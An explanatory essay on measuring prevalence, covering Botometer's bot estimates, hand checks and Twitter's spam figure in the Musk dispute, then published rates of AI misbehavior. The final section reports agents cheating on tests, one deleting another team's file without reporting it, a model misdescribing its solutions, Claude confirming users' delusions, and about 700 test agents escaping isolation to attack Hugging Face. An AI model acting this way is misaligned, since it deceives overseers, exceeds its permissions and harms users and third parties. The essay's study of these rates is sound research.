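Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on lists of known people and known bots. Besides the groups mentioned earlier, it flagged as bots 14% of the female directors on one list and 21.9% of staff at UN Women, and it missed 36% of a list of bots compiled by *New Scientist*. In May 2022 it gave the US president's official account a score of 3.8 out of 5. These lists show that the tool mistakes people for bots and misses real bots. But as Gallwitz and Kreil say, hand-picked lists can't show how reliable it is in an actual study. The samples of flagged accounts are much better evidence of that.

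### Hand checks that found no bots, and one that found many

Checking only the accounts that a tool flagged shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many bots there are, because the tool may have missed some. *Why do people oppose mask wearing?* (He et al., 2021) studied American tweets about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers wanted to remove any bots first, and they avoided this problem by checking a random sample of all the users in their data.

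In a study by He et al., two of the researchers reviewed the profiles, tweets and interactions of 500 users. They compared their judgments on the first 100, agreed on every one, and found no social bots among the 500. Botometer flagged 29 of the 500 (5.8%), but many of these were people who tweeted a lot. The team ignored Botometer's output because they thought removing flagged users could bias their results.

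If both reviewers call every account human, their perfect agreement is no evidence that they could have recognized a bot. The agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Gallwitz and Kreil describe a similar check by Poddar and colleagues, who had used Botometer to exclude bots from a study of opinions on vaccines. Of 675 accounts, 68 scored 0.5 or higher. Only one of these was automated, and it shared articles from a personal blog.

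Other annotators have found many bots. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), annotators labeled 1,525 accounts as bots and 2,010 as humans. All four annotators agreed on 81 to 96% of accounts, depending on the accounts' popularity. Botometer matched their final labels for only 43 to 59% of accounts, while labeling every account human would have matched 57% overall.

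The choice of accounts probably explains much of the difference from the checks that found no bots. This sample included accounts with more than ten million followers, and organizations and celebrities with that many followers often use software to post. Such an account can be automated without pretending to be an ordinary voter, so it could easily count as a bot here and as a human in Gallwitz and Kreil's inspections.

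### What finding none can prove

A population can contain bots even if a sample has none, but the sample limits how many there can plausibly be. If a share p of accounts are bots, the probability that a random sample of n accounts contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true share were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one bot. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper limit at 95% confidence, which they call the rule of three.

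| Sample | Accounts inspected | Social bots found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tweeting about masks (He and colleagues) | 500 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Flagged accounts in the vaccine study (Gallwitz and Kreil) | 121 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Flagged followers of German parties (Gallwitz and Kreil) | 109 | 0 | 2.7% |

The first bound applies to all users in He and colleagues' data, but the data included only tweets with a location attached. Twitter estimated that just 1 to 2% of users allow this. People who run bots have little reason to reveal their location, so bots could have made up a larger share of users in the mask debate as a whole.

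The other two bounds apply only to flagged accounts. For the 270,572 flagged accounts among the German followers, the 2.7% bound comes to about 7,300 bots. To draw conclusions about the remaining followers, Gallwitz and Kreil assume that Botometer does no worse than a random number generator, so bots would be no more common among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. They conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties is zero.

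Zero is the best single guess from this sample, but under the same assumption, up to 2.7% of all 521,991 followers, or about 14,000 accounts, could be bots. The inspection does rule out the original 9.9%, at least for the followers in 2019. If 9.9% of the flagged accounts had been social bots, the chance of finding none among 109 would have been less than one in 80,000.

The assumption about random guessing may be wrong, though. Botometer flagged 51.8% of the German followers, but at the lower threshold of 0.5 it recognized only 39% of the openly automated accounts on Botwiki. If the social bots among the followers resembled those on Botwiki, the tool would have been less likely to flag them than an average follower. The upper limit would then be about 7,300 / 0.39, or almost 19,000 social bots. If the tool caught only one in ten, the limit would be about 73,000, or 14% of followers. Gallwitz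 and Kreil didn't check any unflagged accounts. Checking even 100 would have given a much clearer idea of how many social bots the tool missed.

The 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample are another source of uncertainty. Twitter suspends bots, so missing accounts are more likely than others to have been bots. Each sampled account represents 1,500 flagged accounts, so if all 11 had been social bots, the study would have included about 16,500 social bots. That is still only 0.3% of the 5.1 million accounts that Dunn and colleagues scored.

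### How the defenders reply

Botometer's developers accuse some critics of cherry-picking. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues say that one could choose small groups with many false positives and then argue that no detection tool is valid. That complaint is fair for lists of journalists or Nobel laureates, but not for a sample of every 2,500th account on a list of flagged accounts. Cresci and colleagues also criticize Gallwitz and Kreil's choice of accounts, but they mention only the tests on public figures. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", and Cresci and colleagues are right that results from one tool can't show this.

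Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by a narrower definition of a bot than its own. Botometer looks for automation, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil looked for malicious software posing as people. The difference matters, but Botometer's counts are too high even under the broader definition. Five of the 121 vaccine accounts were bots by that definition, or 4%. Among the German followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that had posted through game apps or shared posts from other platforms. Even if all eight counted as partly automated, they would make up 7% of the 109.

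A related and fair complaint is that Gallwitz and Kreil published no rules for labeling accounts and treated suspended accounts inconsistently. They also knew that every account they inspected had been flagged, and they had already argued in public that such flags were wrong. It would have been better to mix in unflagged accounts and hide the scores from the inspectors. But they published their list of accounts with comments on each one, so anyone who disagreed could look at the same accounts. When they contacted the researchers behind other Botometer studies, most wouldn't share their lists.

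Another reply is that the tool has improved, and Yang and colleagues stress that they upgrade it regularly. The German inspection used version 3, and the vaccine data came from 2017 to 2019, so neither tests version 4. But better software in 2020 doesn't correct the estimates researchers had already published. And in May 2022, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, the tool still gave inactive accounts high scores, although its website now warned that these might be inaccurate.

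The defenders' stronger point is that well-made bots can pass inspection. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes a 2017 experiment by Cresci and colleagues in which crowd workers recognized traditional spam bots and genuine users but failed to spot newer "social spambots". *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reports that tens of people tried to start conversations with bots of this kind, some of which used photographs of attractive young women, but never got a reply.

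The upper bound is higher if inspectors recognize only some of the bots they see. If they recognized half, the upper bound for the flagged German followers would be 5.5% rather than 2.7%. For the result to be compatible with 9.9%, Gallwitz and Kreil would have had to miss more than 70% of the social bots they inspected. That seems unlikely for active accounts, given how closely they looked. They had also confirmed the identity of one account holder, a pediatrician, so that account was not a disguised bot they had missed.

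It is more plausible that hand checks missed bots among accounts with a single tweet, which offer almost nothing to inspect. An account created in bulk and sold as a follower would look the same as one left by a person who lost interest. Gallwitz and Kreil counted these accounts as human because they found no sign of automation, but labeling them "unknown" would have been safer.

Finally, outside inspectors can see only public information. In the Nieman Lab article, Yang and Menczer point out that outsiders lack the IP addresses and phone numbers available to Twitter. They add that coordinated accounts can look normal individually but behave so similarly that a single operator almost certainly controls them. An inspector who looks at every 2,500th account would not notice this. Thieltges and colleagues note that in hand labeling generally, even annotators who all agree could all be overlooking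 a class of bots.

This is a good reason not to treat any hand check as final, but it doesn't support Botometer's counts. Botometer also used only public data, and according to Yang and colleagues, people had labeled half of version 4's 14 training datasets by hand. If people can't recognize bots from public information, those labels are unreliable too. Only Twitter could check whether a few hundred ordinary-looking accounts had all logged in from the same address.

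## Why did Twitter's own data not settle the dispute with Musk?

Unlike outside researchers, Twitter could draw random samples from a list of its users and see private information about each account. Its estimate that fewer than 5% of users were false or spam accounts still became central to a legal fight over a $44 billion takeover. Neither of the two court cases that followed established whether the estimate was right.

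On April 25, 2022, Musk agreed to buy Twitter without first examining its records. On July 8 he tried to cancel the purchase, claiming, among other things, that Twitter had understated its spam problem. Twitter sued him four days later, and Musk countersued. *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reprints Twitter's answer to the countersuit, which quotes each of Musk's claims and responds to it. Much of what the public knows about either side's figures comes from this document.

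### How Twitter got its figure

Each day Twitter randomly sampled about 100 "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), or about 9,000 a quarter. An account counted as an mDAU if it logged in that day through Twitter's website, a paid Twitter product or an app that could show ads.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Twitter in June 2022 how it calculated the share of false and spam accounts. Wilson Sonsini (2022), Twitter's law firm, replied that several trained reviewers examined each sampled account independently. The reviewers could see the public profile and private data, such as contact details and how and when the user had registered. They labeled an account false or spam if it broke at least one of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.

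The sample came from the users who remained after Twitter had removed the spam it knew about. According to Twitter's lawyers, its systems typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day and locked millions more each week for failing a CAPTCHA or a phone check. The 5% therefore refers to the spam accounts these systems had missed. Musk's lawyers asked why Twitter didn't use the same systems to count spam, but they would presumably have found very little in the sample because those accounts had already got past them.

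### Were 9,000 accounts enough?

Musk's lawyers stressed that 100 accounts a day was less than 0.00005% of Twitter's daily users. Twitter's lawyers called it an elementary error to judge a sample by its size relative to the population, and they were right. For a random sample of n accounts, of which a share p are false or spam, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 5% and n at 9,000, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points either way. The number of users on the site doesn't appear in the formula. The margin does shrink when the sample is a large part of the population, but even on a site with only 100,000 users it would be 0.43 points.

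A single day's sample of 100 accounts would have a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, but Twitter combined about 90 such samples each quarter. If 10% of daily users had been false or spam, and the reviewers had recognized them, a quarter's sample would have contained about 900 of them. Twitter's estimate implies that the reviewers found fewer than 450. The difference is almost 16 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

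This depends on the sample being random. Musk's lawyers alleged that Twitter's executives couldn't explain how the company chose the accounts. Twitter replied that it had told Musk the process was random.

### What the reviewers could get wrong

A larger sample doesn't correct the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose that 10% of users were false or spam, but that the reviewers recognized only half of them and never mislabeled a genuine user. Twitter would then have estimated about 5%, whether it sampled 9,000 accounts or 9 million. The larger sample would have reduced the margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points, but the estimate would still have been half the true figure.

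Having several people review each account doesn't help if a fake account's convincing registration history fools them all. Twitter didn't tell the SEC how often its reviewers agreed. It acknowledged in its annual report that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the actual number could be higher.

Musk's lawyers complained that Twitter had answered their questions with a six-page memo that left out how many warning signs an account needed to count as spam and how often the company overruled its reviewers. Twitter replied that it had explained its criteria and handed over the reviewers' decision on every account sampled in a certain period. It also claimed that Musk later admitted he hadn't read the summary it had prepared for him. If so, his complaint of secrecy was weaker, but the public still couldn't see the detailed criteria or the decisions.

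Private data also can't settle what to count, since Twitter's rules allow some bots and forbid spam that people post by hand. In Nieman Lab, Yang and Menczer describe accounts that are hard to classify under any definition, because someone has hacked, bought or rented them, or because the owner lets an organization post on their behalf. A reviewer who could see every login would still have to decide whether to count an account of that last kind as genuine.

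### Which users were in the denominator?

Musk's lawyers found an apparent contradiction in Twitter's records. In the first quarter of 2022, Twitter suspended more than 14 million accounts that it had counted as mDAU during the same quarter. That is 6% of the 229 million daily users it reported, so if most of the suspended accounts were spam, the spam share might seem to be above 5% even before anyone reviewed any accounts.

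Twitter replied that these accounts had added less than 1 million to the daily average. Both numbers can be right, because each of the 14 million accounts counts once in that total however briefly it was active, while an account that was active on nine days out of 90 adds only a tenth of a user to the daily average. For 14 million accounts to add less than 1 million, Twitter must have counted them on fewer than 6.5 days each, on average. They would then make up at most 0.4% of daily users. Twitter also said that it suspends accounts for reasons other than spam, and that its reviewers could have sampled these accounts on any day before their suspension.

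The share of accounts that are spam can be much higher over a quarter than on any single day. Suppose the same 95 people log in every day for 90 days, along with five spam accounts, and Twitter suspends each spam account after nine days and a new one replaces it. On any given day, 5% of active accounts are spam. Over the whole quarter, 50 different spam accounts have been active alongside the 95 people, so 34% of all the accounts were spam. An advertiser who pays for today's audience needs the daily figure, while the quarterly figure is more relevant to how many spam accounts people manage to create.

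Twitter also made a mistake in the denominator, its count of mDAU. In March 2019 it introduced a feature that let people link several accounts, and it then counted all the linked accounts as active whenever the main account took an action. Twitter had full access to the data, but Wilson Sonsini told the SEC that Twitter's data scientists discovered the error only three years later, in March 2022, while looking into possible new features. The overcount was less than 1% of mDAU in the quarters for which Twitter still had data, so it would hardly have changed the spam estimate.

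### The 8.5% that did not count bots

Researchers have also cited "5% to 8.5%" as the share of bots on Twitter, combining two figures from the company's 2014 securities filing. The 8.5% referred to users of third-party apps that may have contacted Twitter's servers for updates without any discernible action by the user, as Marketing-Interactive reported in *Twitter denies report that 23 million users are not human* (2014). It was not an estimate of bots, since a person's app could do this by refreshing their feed in the background. Twitter's PR agency said the figure had nothing to do with tweeting.

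Some of these accounts may have been bots, but the figure doesn't separate them from people reading tweets. Twitter also corrected a broader figure in the same disclosures, for users of apps that could contact Twitter automatically. It lowered that figure from 14% to 11% after finding that it had included some users of its own apps, according to MarTech's *Twitter Flips Reporting, Claims 3% More Users Saw Ads In Q2* (2014).

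The 5% came from a separate internal review, in which Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its *monthly* users. The two figures therefore aren't the ends of a range. This 5% also isn't directly comparable with the one in the Musk dispute, which was a share of monetizable daily active users (mDAU). Twitter repeated "fewer than 5%" in its filings for years, which made the share look more stable than the evidence supported. Twitter told the court that its quarterly estimates fluctuated but were always below 5%.

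### The rival estimates

Musk's side produced several figures of its own, and none of them measured the same thing as Twitter's:

| Figure | Source | Accounts counted | Population | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Twitter | False or spam accounts | mDAU | Human review with private data |
| 33% | Musk's lawyers | False or spam accounts | Accounts that publicly tweeted or liked | Botometer, first week of July 2022 |
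| At least 10% | Musk's lawyers | False or spam accounts | mDAU | Calculated from the 33% |
| 13.7% | Cyabra, May 2022 | Spam and bot accounts | Accounts on Twitter | Machine learning, public data |
| 11% | Cyabra, for Musk | Spam and bot accounts | All users | Machine learning, data supplied by Twitter |
| 5.3% | CounterAction, for Musk | Fake accounts | All users | Commissioned analysis |

The 33% came from the "Firehose", Twitter's stream of all public tweets and likes. Only about 30% of mDAU tweet or like anything publicly, so Musk's lawyers couldn't see the other 70%. They assumed all of these unseen accounts were genuine, which gave 0.33 × 0.30, or about 10% of mDAU. They called this a floor, since any false accounts among them would raise it.

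That assumption favored Twitter, but the other steps didn't. The calculation assumes that every account Botometer flagged was false or spam, although the tool looks for automation and makes many mistakes. It also assumes that the accounts in the Firehose were all mDAU, but Twitter's lawyers objected that many were not. For example, a script that posts through Twitter's programming interface may never open the website or an app with ads.

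If 20 of every 100 visible accounts were not mDAU, and all 20 were bots, then only 13 of the 33 flagged accounts would belong to the 80 visible mDAU, which is 16%. The supposed floor would then be 0.16 × 0.30, or just under 5%. Nobody outside Twitter knew how many visible accounts were not mDAU, so Musk's lawyers could not rule this out.

Twitter's lawyers also objected that nobody could check the 33% because Musk hadn't said what score made an account a bot. Botometer's developers had warned against counting bots with an arbitrary threshold. In their Nieman Lab article, written before Musk's lawyers produced the 33%, Yang and Menczer add that any threshold will produce some mistakes. Twitter's lawyers made a weaker argument when they noted that Botometer had given Musk's own account 4 out of 5, since one wrongly flagged celebrity doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

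Musk's lawyers also claimed that false or spam accounts made up about 14% of the users who saw ads. This looks like the same 10% estimate with a smaller denominator. The lawyers said that about 65 million fewer users saw ads than the 238 million counted in mDAU. That leaves 173 million, and 10% of 238 million is about 14% of 173 million. In that case, the 14% figure is right only if practically all the false accounts saw ads.

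The firms that Musk hired produced lower estimates. Cyabra, an Israeli company, had published its 13.7% estimate before it worked for him. Duffy and Fung, in *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter*, report that Cyabra's second estimate was 11% of all users, and that it couldn't produce one for monetizable daily active users (mDAU). Cyabra's algorithm considers when an account posts, how fluent its language is and whether it jumps between topics. The company's chief executive, Dan Brahmy, said the algorithm would probably flag a real person such as his own grandmother.

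Cyabra reported its 11% estimate with about 80% confidence, and CounterAction reported its 5.3% estimate with 90% confidence. A confidence level normally applies to a range, such as 9 to 13%. Without the range, readers can't tell how far off either estimate might be.

Both firms had reached their estimates by early July, around the time Musk tried to cancel the deal, saying spam was "wildly higher" than 5%. Twitter's lawyer told the court in September that neither estimate supported this claim, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims*. The 5.3% estimate clearly did not. Cyabra's 11% would be more than double Twitter's 5% limit if it applied to mDAU, but Cyabra had measured a different population.

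### Who could have checked?

Both sides had a reason to prefer their own number. Musk needed a high estimate once he wanted to leave the deal, while Twitter benefited from a low one because advertisers pay to reach people. Musk's lawyers alleged that executives' bonuses had depended partly on mDAU since 2021, which Twitter dismissed as irrelevant. In August 2022 a whistleblower questioned whether the company had an incentive to measure spam properly, according to CTV News' *Twitter was questioned by US SEC over bots user numbers in June* (2022). Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, argued that the company was strongly motivated to remove spam because it harms users, but a company can want to remove spam and still not want to publish a high estimate of what remains.

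The SEC asked Twitter about its method, though WABE's *SEC questions Twitter on how it counts fake accounts* (2022) notes that such questions can be routine. Wilson Sonsini, answering for Twitter, described the review and said Twitter didn't think the extra detail mattered enough to investors to include in its filings.

Musk had more access than any academic researcher, but the public data he received lacked the private signals that Twitter considered necessary. Twitter admitted that the historical data also left out accounts it had already suspended for spam. Musk's lawyers said Twitter had ignored their offer to have a third party review the data to protect users' privacy, but Twitter denied this.

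Such a review could have been small. If the true share was 10% and Twitter's reviewers had missed half of the false and spam accounts, about 5.3% of the accounts they had labeled genuine would have been false or spam. Independent reviewers who checked 500 of these accounts with the same private data would have expected to find about 26. Finding only one or two would have been strong evidence for Twitter's estimate, if both sides had first agreed on what counted as spam.

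### What the courts decided

The Delaware case never reached trial because Musk agreed in October 2022 to pay the original price. Twitter had argued that the merger agreement contained no promise about spam, and that errors in its SEC filings would release Musk only if they had a "material adverse effect" on the company. Even if the case had gone to trial, the court could have accepted these arguments without deciding how many accounts were false.

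The second case was about what Musk had told investors. On March 20, 2026, a San Francisco jury found that two of his tweets from May 2022 were materially false or misleading (Stan, 2026, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*). On May 13, Musk wrote that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for details on whether fake and spam accounts made up less than 5% of users. On May 17, he wrote that the deal "cannot move forward" until Twitter's chief executive proved that the share was below 5%. He also suggested in the second tweet that the share could be far above 20%, according to a Taiwanese news story (方, 2026, *美法官駁回馬斯克上訴 維持推特投資人詐欺判決*).

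On July 6, Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the first tweet, and Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) quotes him as finding "substantial evidence of falsity" in it. He also held that a jury could conclude that Musk had used bots as a pretext to get out of the deal. He cleared Musk of liability for the second tweet, without finding that its claim about bots was true, because the stock market hadn't reacted to it and so it hadn't cost investors money.

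The court therefore did not determine the share of bots. It did not need to, because a statement that a deal is on hold can be false whatever that share is.

Musk asked a federal appeals court on November 23 to overturn the verdict, which a lawyer for the shareholders has said could cost him $2.6 billion plus interest. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026), he argues that the shareholders failed to link the fall in Twitter's share price to anything false in the first tweet. He also argues that many of them probably didn't rely on the tweet when they sold their shares. The appeals court could rule on both arguments without considering how many bots there were.

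## What rates of AI misbehavior have been published, and can they be compared?

The companies that run AI models are in much the same position as Twitter was. They hold records that outsiders can't see, and they would rather publish a low number than a high one. They have published some rates of misbehavior in real use, but many of the percentages in the news come from tests.

Two studies report rates from real conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), led by Anthropic researchers, searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude for cases where the AI might distort what users believe, value or do.

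The tests mostly measure cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own over many steps, cheats if it gets a good result by a route it wasn't supposed to take. The security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the highest rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks, and *最新安全评估报告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, gives the results in detail. A smaller set of results comes from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post about a benchmark still in development.

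The last row of the table comes from a single incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. The evaluation group METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Behavior counted | Rate | Unit | Population | Detector and human check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07%; 0.01% | Weekly users; messages | ChatGPT, 2025 | Automated system; outside experts reviewed the definitions | OpenAI |
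| User shows signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%; 0.05% | Weekly users; messages | ChatGPT, 2025 | Same | OpenAI |
| User seems unusually attached to ChatGPT | 0.15%; 0.03% | Weekly users; messages | ChatGPT, 2025 | Same | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations | Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | Two Claude models, compared with human labels | Sharma and colleagues |
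| User's beliefs apparently were distorted | 0.048% | Conversations | Same | Claude | Sharma and colleagues |
| Agent tried to cheat | 7.8–14.1% | Runs | Five models on hacking tasks | Researchers reviewed the runs | Zhidongxi |
| Agent cheated | 0.8–62.8% | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 20 models in 25 scenarios | Gray Swan's scoring | Gray Swan, InternetUA |
| Agent took a forbidden shortcut | About 10% and 30% | Runs | Two Claude models on one benchmark | Automated graders; the author read some runs | peralice |
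| Agent joined an attack | About 700 of 1,200 | Agents | Agents using one message board | AI agents and investigators read the logs | METR |

The highest rate is more than 6,000 times the lowest, a far wider spread than among the estimates of bot prevalence. Very little of this spread reflects disagreement, because hardly any of the rows measure the same thing.

### Users in distress are not AI misbehavior

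OpenAI's rates for real use describe the users rather than ChatGPT's answers, most of which may have been good. Misbehavior would be a bad answer to someone in distress, and OpenAI didn't publish how often that happens in real use, only how much the rate has fallen. It estimates that bad answers fell by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. The current rates can't be worked out from these reductions, since a 65% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

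OpenAI did publish absolute rates for test conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. An automated grader judged whether each answer complied with the company's guidelines. Turning its scores around gives the share of answers that didn't comply, before and after the same update to GPT-5:

| Topic | Bad answers in tests, before | After | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
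| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests overstated the improvement for two of the three topics and roughly matched it for the third, suicide. So even the change in a test score doesn't reliably predict the change in real use.

The rates for users have a different problem, which is false alarms. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If its detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages, it would produce about as many false alarms as there are estimated cases. The false positive rate worked out earlier for Botometer, about 2.5%, would produce 250 times as many. OpenAI's detector must be far more specific than that for the estimate to be meaningful, and it may well be, since an explicit statement about suicide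 is easier to recognize than a bot. But the company gives neither the detector's precision nor its recall. It acknowledges the problem of false alarms in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change materially.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and they agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of the model answers they rated, about as often as the volunteers who labeled bots for Varol and colleagues. If the clinicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been wrong about 13 to 18% of the time, which is a lot of noise for measuring failure rates of 3 to 9%. The clinicians were rating ChatGPT's answers, so their agreement is no evidence about whether the detector identifies the right users.

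### What counts as severe?

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring AI conduct. They distinguish three ways a conversation could leave people worse at running their own lives. The AI might distort their picture of reality, make moral judgments for them, or make decisions for them that ought to reflect their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on each of the three.

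The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, users believed that a government agency or their relatives were persecuting them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED".

The researchers also looked for actual problems, not just potential ones, by checking for signs that users had adopted the distorted beliefs, such as acting on them. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045 to 0.052%). They think the true figure is probably higher, because people who later regret following Claude's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

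That interval is narrow because the sample is huge, and it covers only sampling error. Classification errors could matter much more, as with the 14 million accounts that Varol and colleagues scored. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly labeled one in every 2,000 ordinary conversations as showing distorted beliefs, those errors alone would account for about the whole 0.048%.

The researchers compared the classifier with human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe conversations, so it would pass on any set where fewer than 5% were severe. Claude is surely better than that program. But the test counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, and the measured rate of severe cases depends on how often the classifier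 makes that mistake.

The initial screening had a smaller effect. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale, so it probably lowered the published rates by around a tenth.

The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. Anthropic's summary of the study describes severe cases as ones where the user's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised". Sharma and colleagues' rating guide sets a lower bar for distorting reality, and lists "provides fabricated information" as severe. By that wording, an AI that invented a source for a student's essay could be rated severe, as could one that confirmed a delusion. For the other two problems, the guide largely describes what the user does. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner counts as a severe case if they rely on Claude this way for enough decisions, though many people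 would say that Claude was only doing what the user asked.

Finally, the average depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall without any change in Claude.

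Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A similar shift may explain this, since Sharma and colleagues say that the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. They don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

### Why a rate in chosen scenarios is not a rate in use

Gray Swan's rates measure what the model did, so they are more relevant to misbehavior than OpenAI's. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

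The 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the agent attempts each variant of a scenario five times. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in every scenario and then averages the 25 shares. A rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats about equally rarely in all of them. Someone deciding where to use the model would want to know which. (Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of *scenarios*, which is impossible, since one scenario out of 25 is already 4%.)

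Each scenario counts for 4% of the result, however often anything like it comes up at work. That is reasonable for a test, but it means that the average isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter cheating. It may not even put models in the right order. Take two invented models, and suppose that half of the tasks in a test offer a tempting shortcut but only 1% of real tasks do:

| | Model A | Model B |
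|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks with a tempting shortcut | 10% | 4% |
| Cheating on other tasks | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Rate in the test | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Rate in use | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Model A looks more than twice as bad in the test, but its users see less than half as much cheating. Estimating the rate in use from the test result requires knowing how often real tasks offer shortcuts, which usually only the developer could find out.

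The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is probably too large to be due only to the choice of scenarios. I expect most sensible sets of tasks would rank those two models in the same order.

Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Gray Swan puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%, according to InternetUA. On the benchmark that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable's cheating there came from two environments, and without them its rate would have been close to zero.

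The same post shows how hard the labels are to check. The automated graders had marked some of Fable's runs as cheating, and after skimming those runs the author assumed the graders were faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, the graders were right. The numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference was material. Hand checks of bot labels mostly exposed false alarms, but a quick hand check here would have rejected correct flags, because the evidence included a misleading explanation by the model.

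AISI's rates fall in a narrower range. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models. AISI counted any attempt to go beyond the task or break its rules, such as searching the internet for a ready-made solution. Such a search breaks the rules of a hacking test, but it might be a normal part of an office task.

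Human review can remove false alarms from such rates, but it can't recover cases that were never flagged. The US standards institute NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported from its own review of agent tests. Because its review tool may have missed other cases, NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool and warns against reading them as absolute claims about any model. Gallwitz and Kreil's samples of flagged accounts likewise couldn't reveal bots that had not been flagged.

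Developers' own tests can also be easy to misread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives error rates on "Production Benchmarks". These benchmarks consist of conversations resembling difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI states that the error rates don't represent average traffic, although the benchmarks' name suggests a sample of real use.

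Tests can also underestimate misbehavior. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed during internal use in ways that none of the earlier tests had captured, so those tests provided no rate for these failures. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* could not rule this out for an average over 24 environments.

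### Seven hundred cases, or one?

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started an experiment in which tens of thousands of agents attempted hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as part of an effort to get passing scores on their tasks.

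How often did the agents misbehave? METR's figures support several answers:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Share of the agents on the message board | 58% |
| Share of all agents, if OpenAI launched 20,000 | 3.5% |
| Share of all agents, if OpenAI launched 70,000 | 1% |

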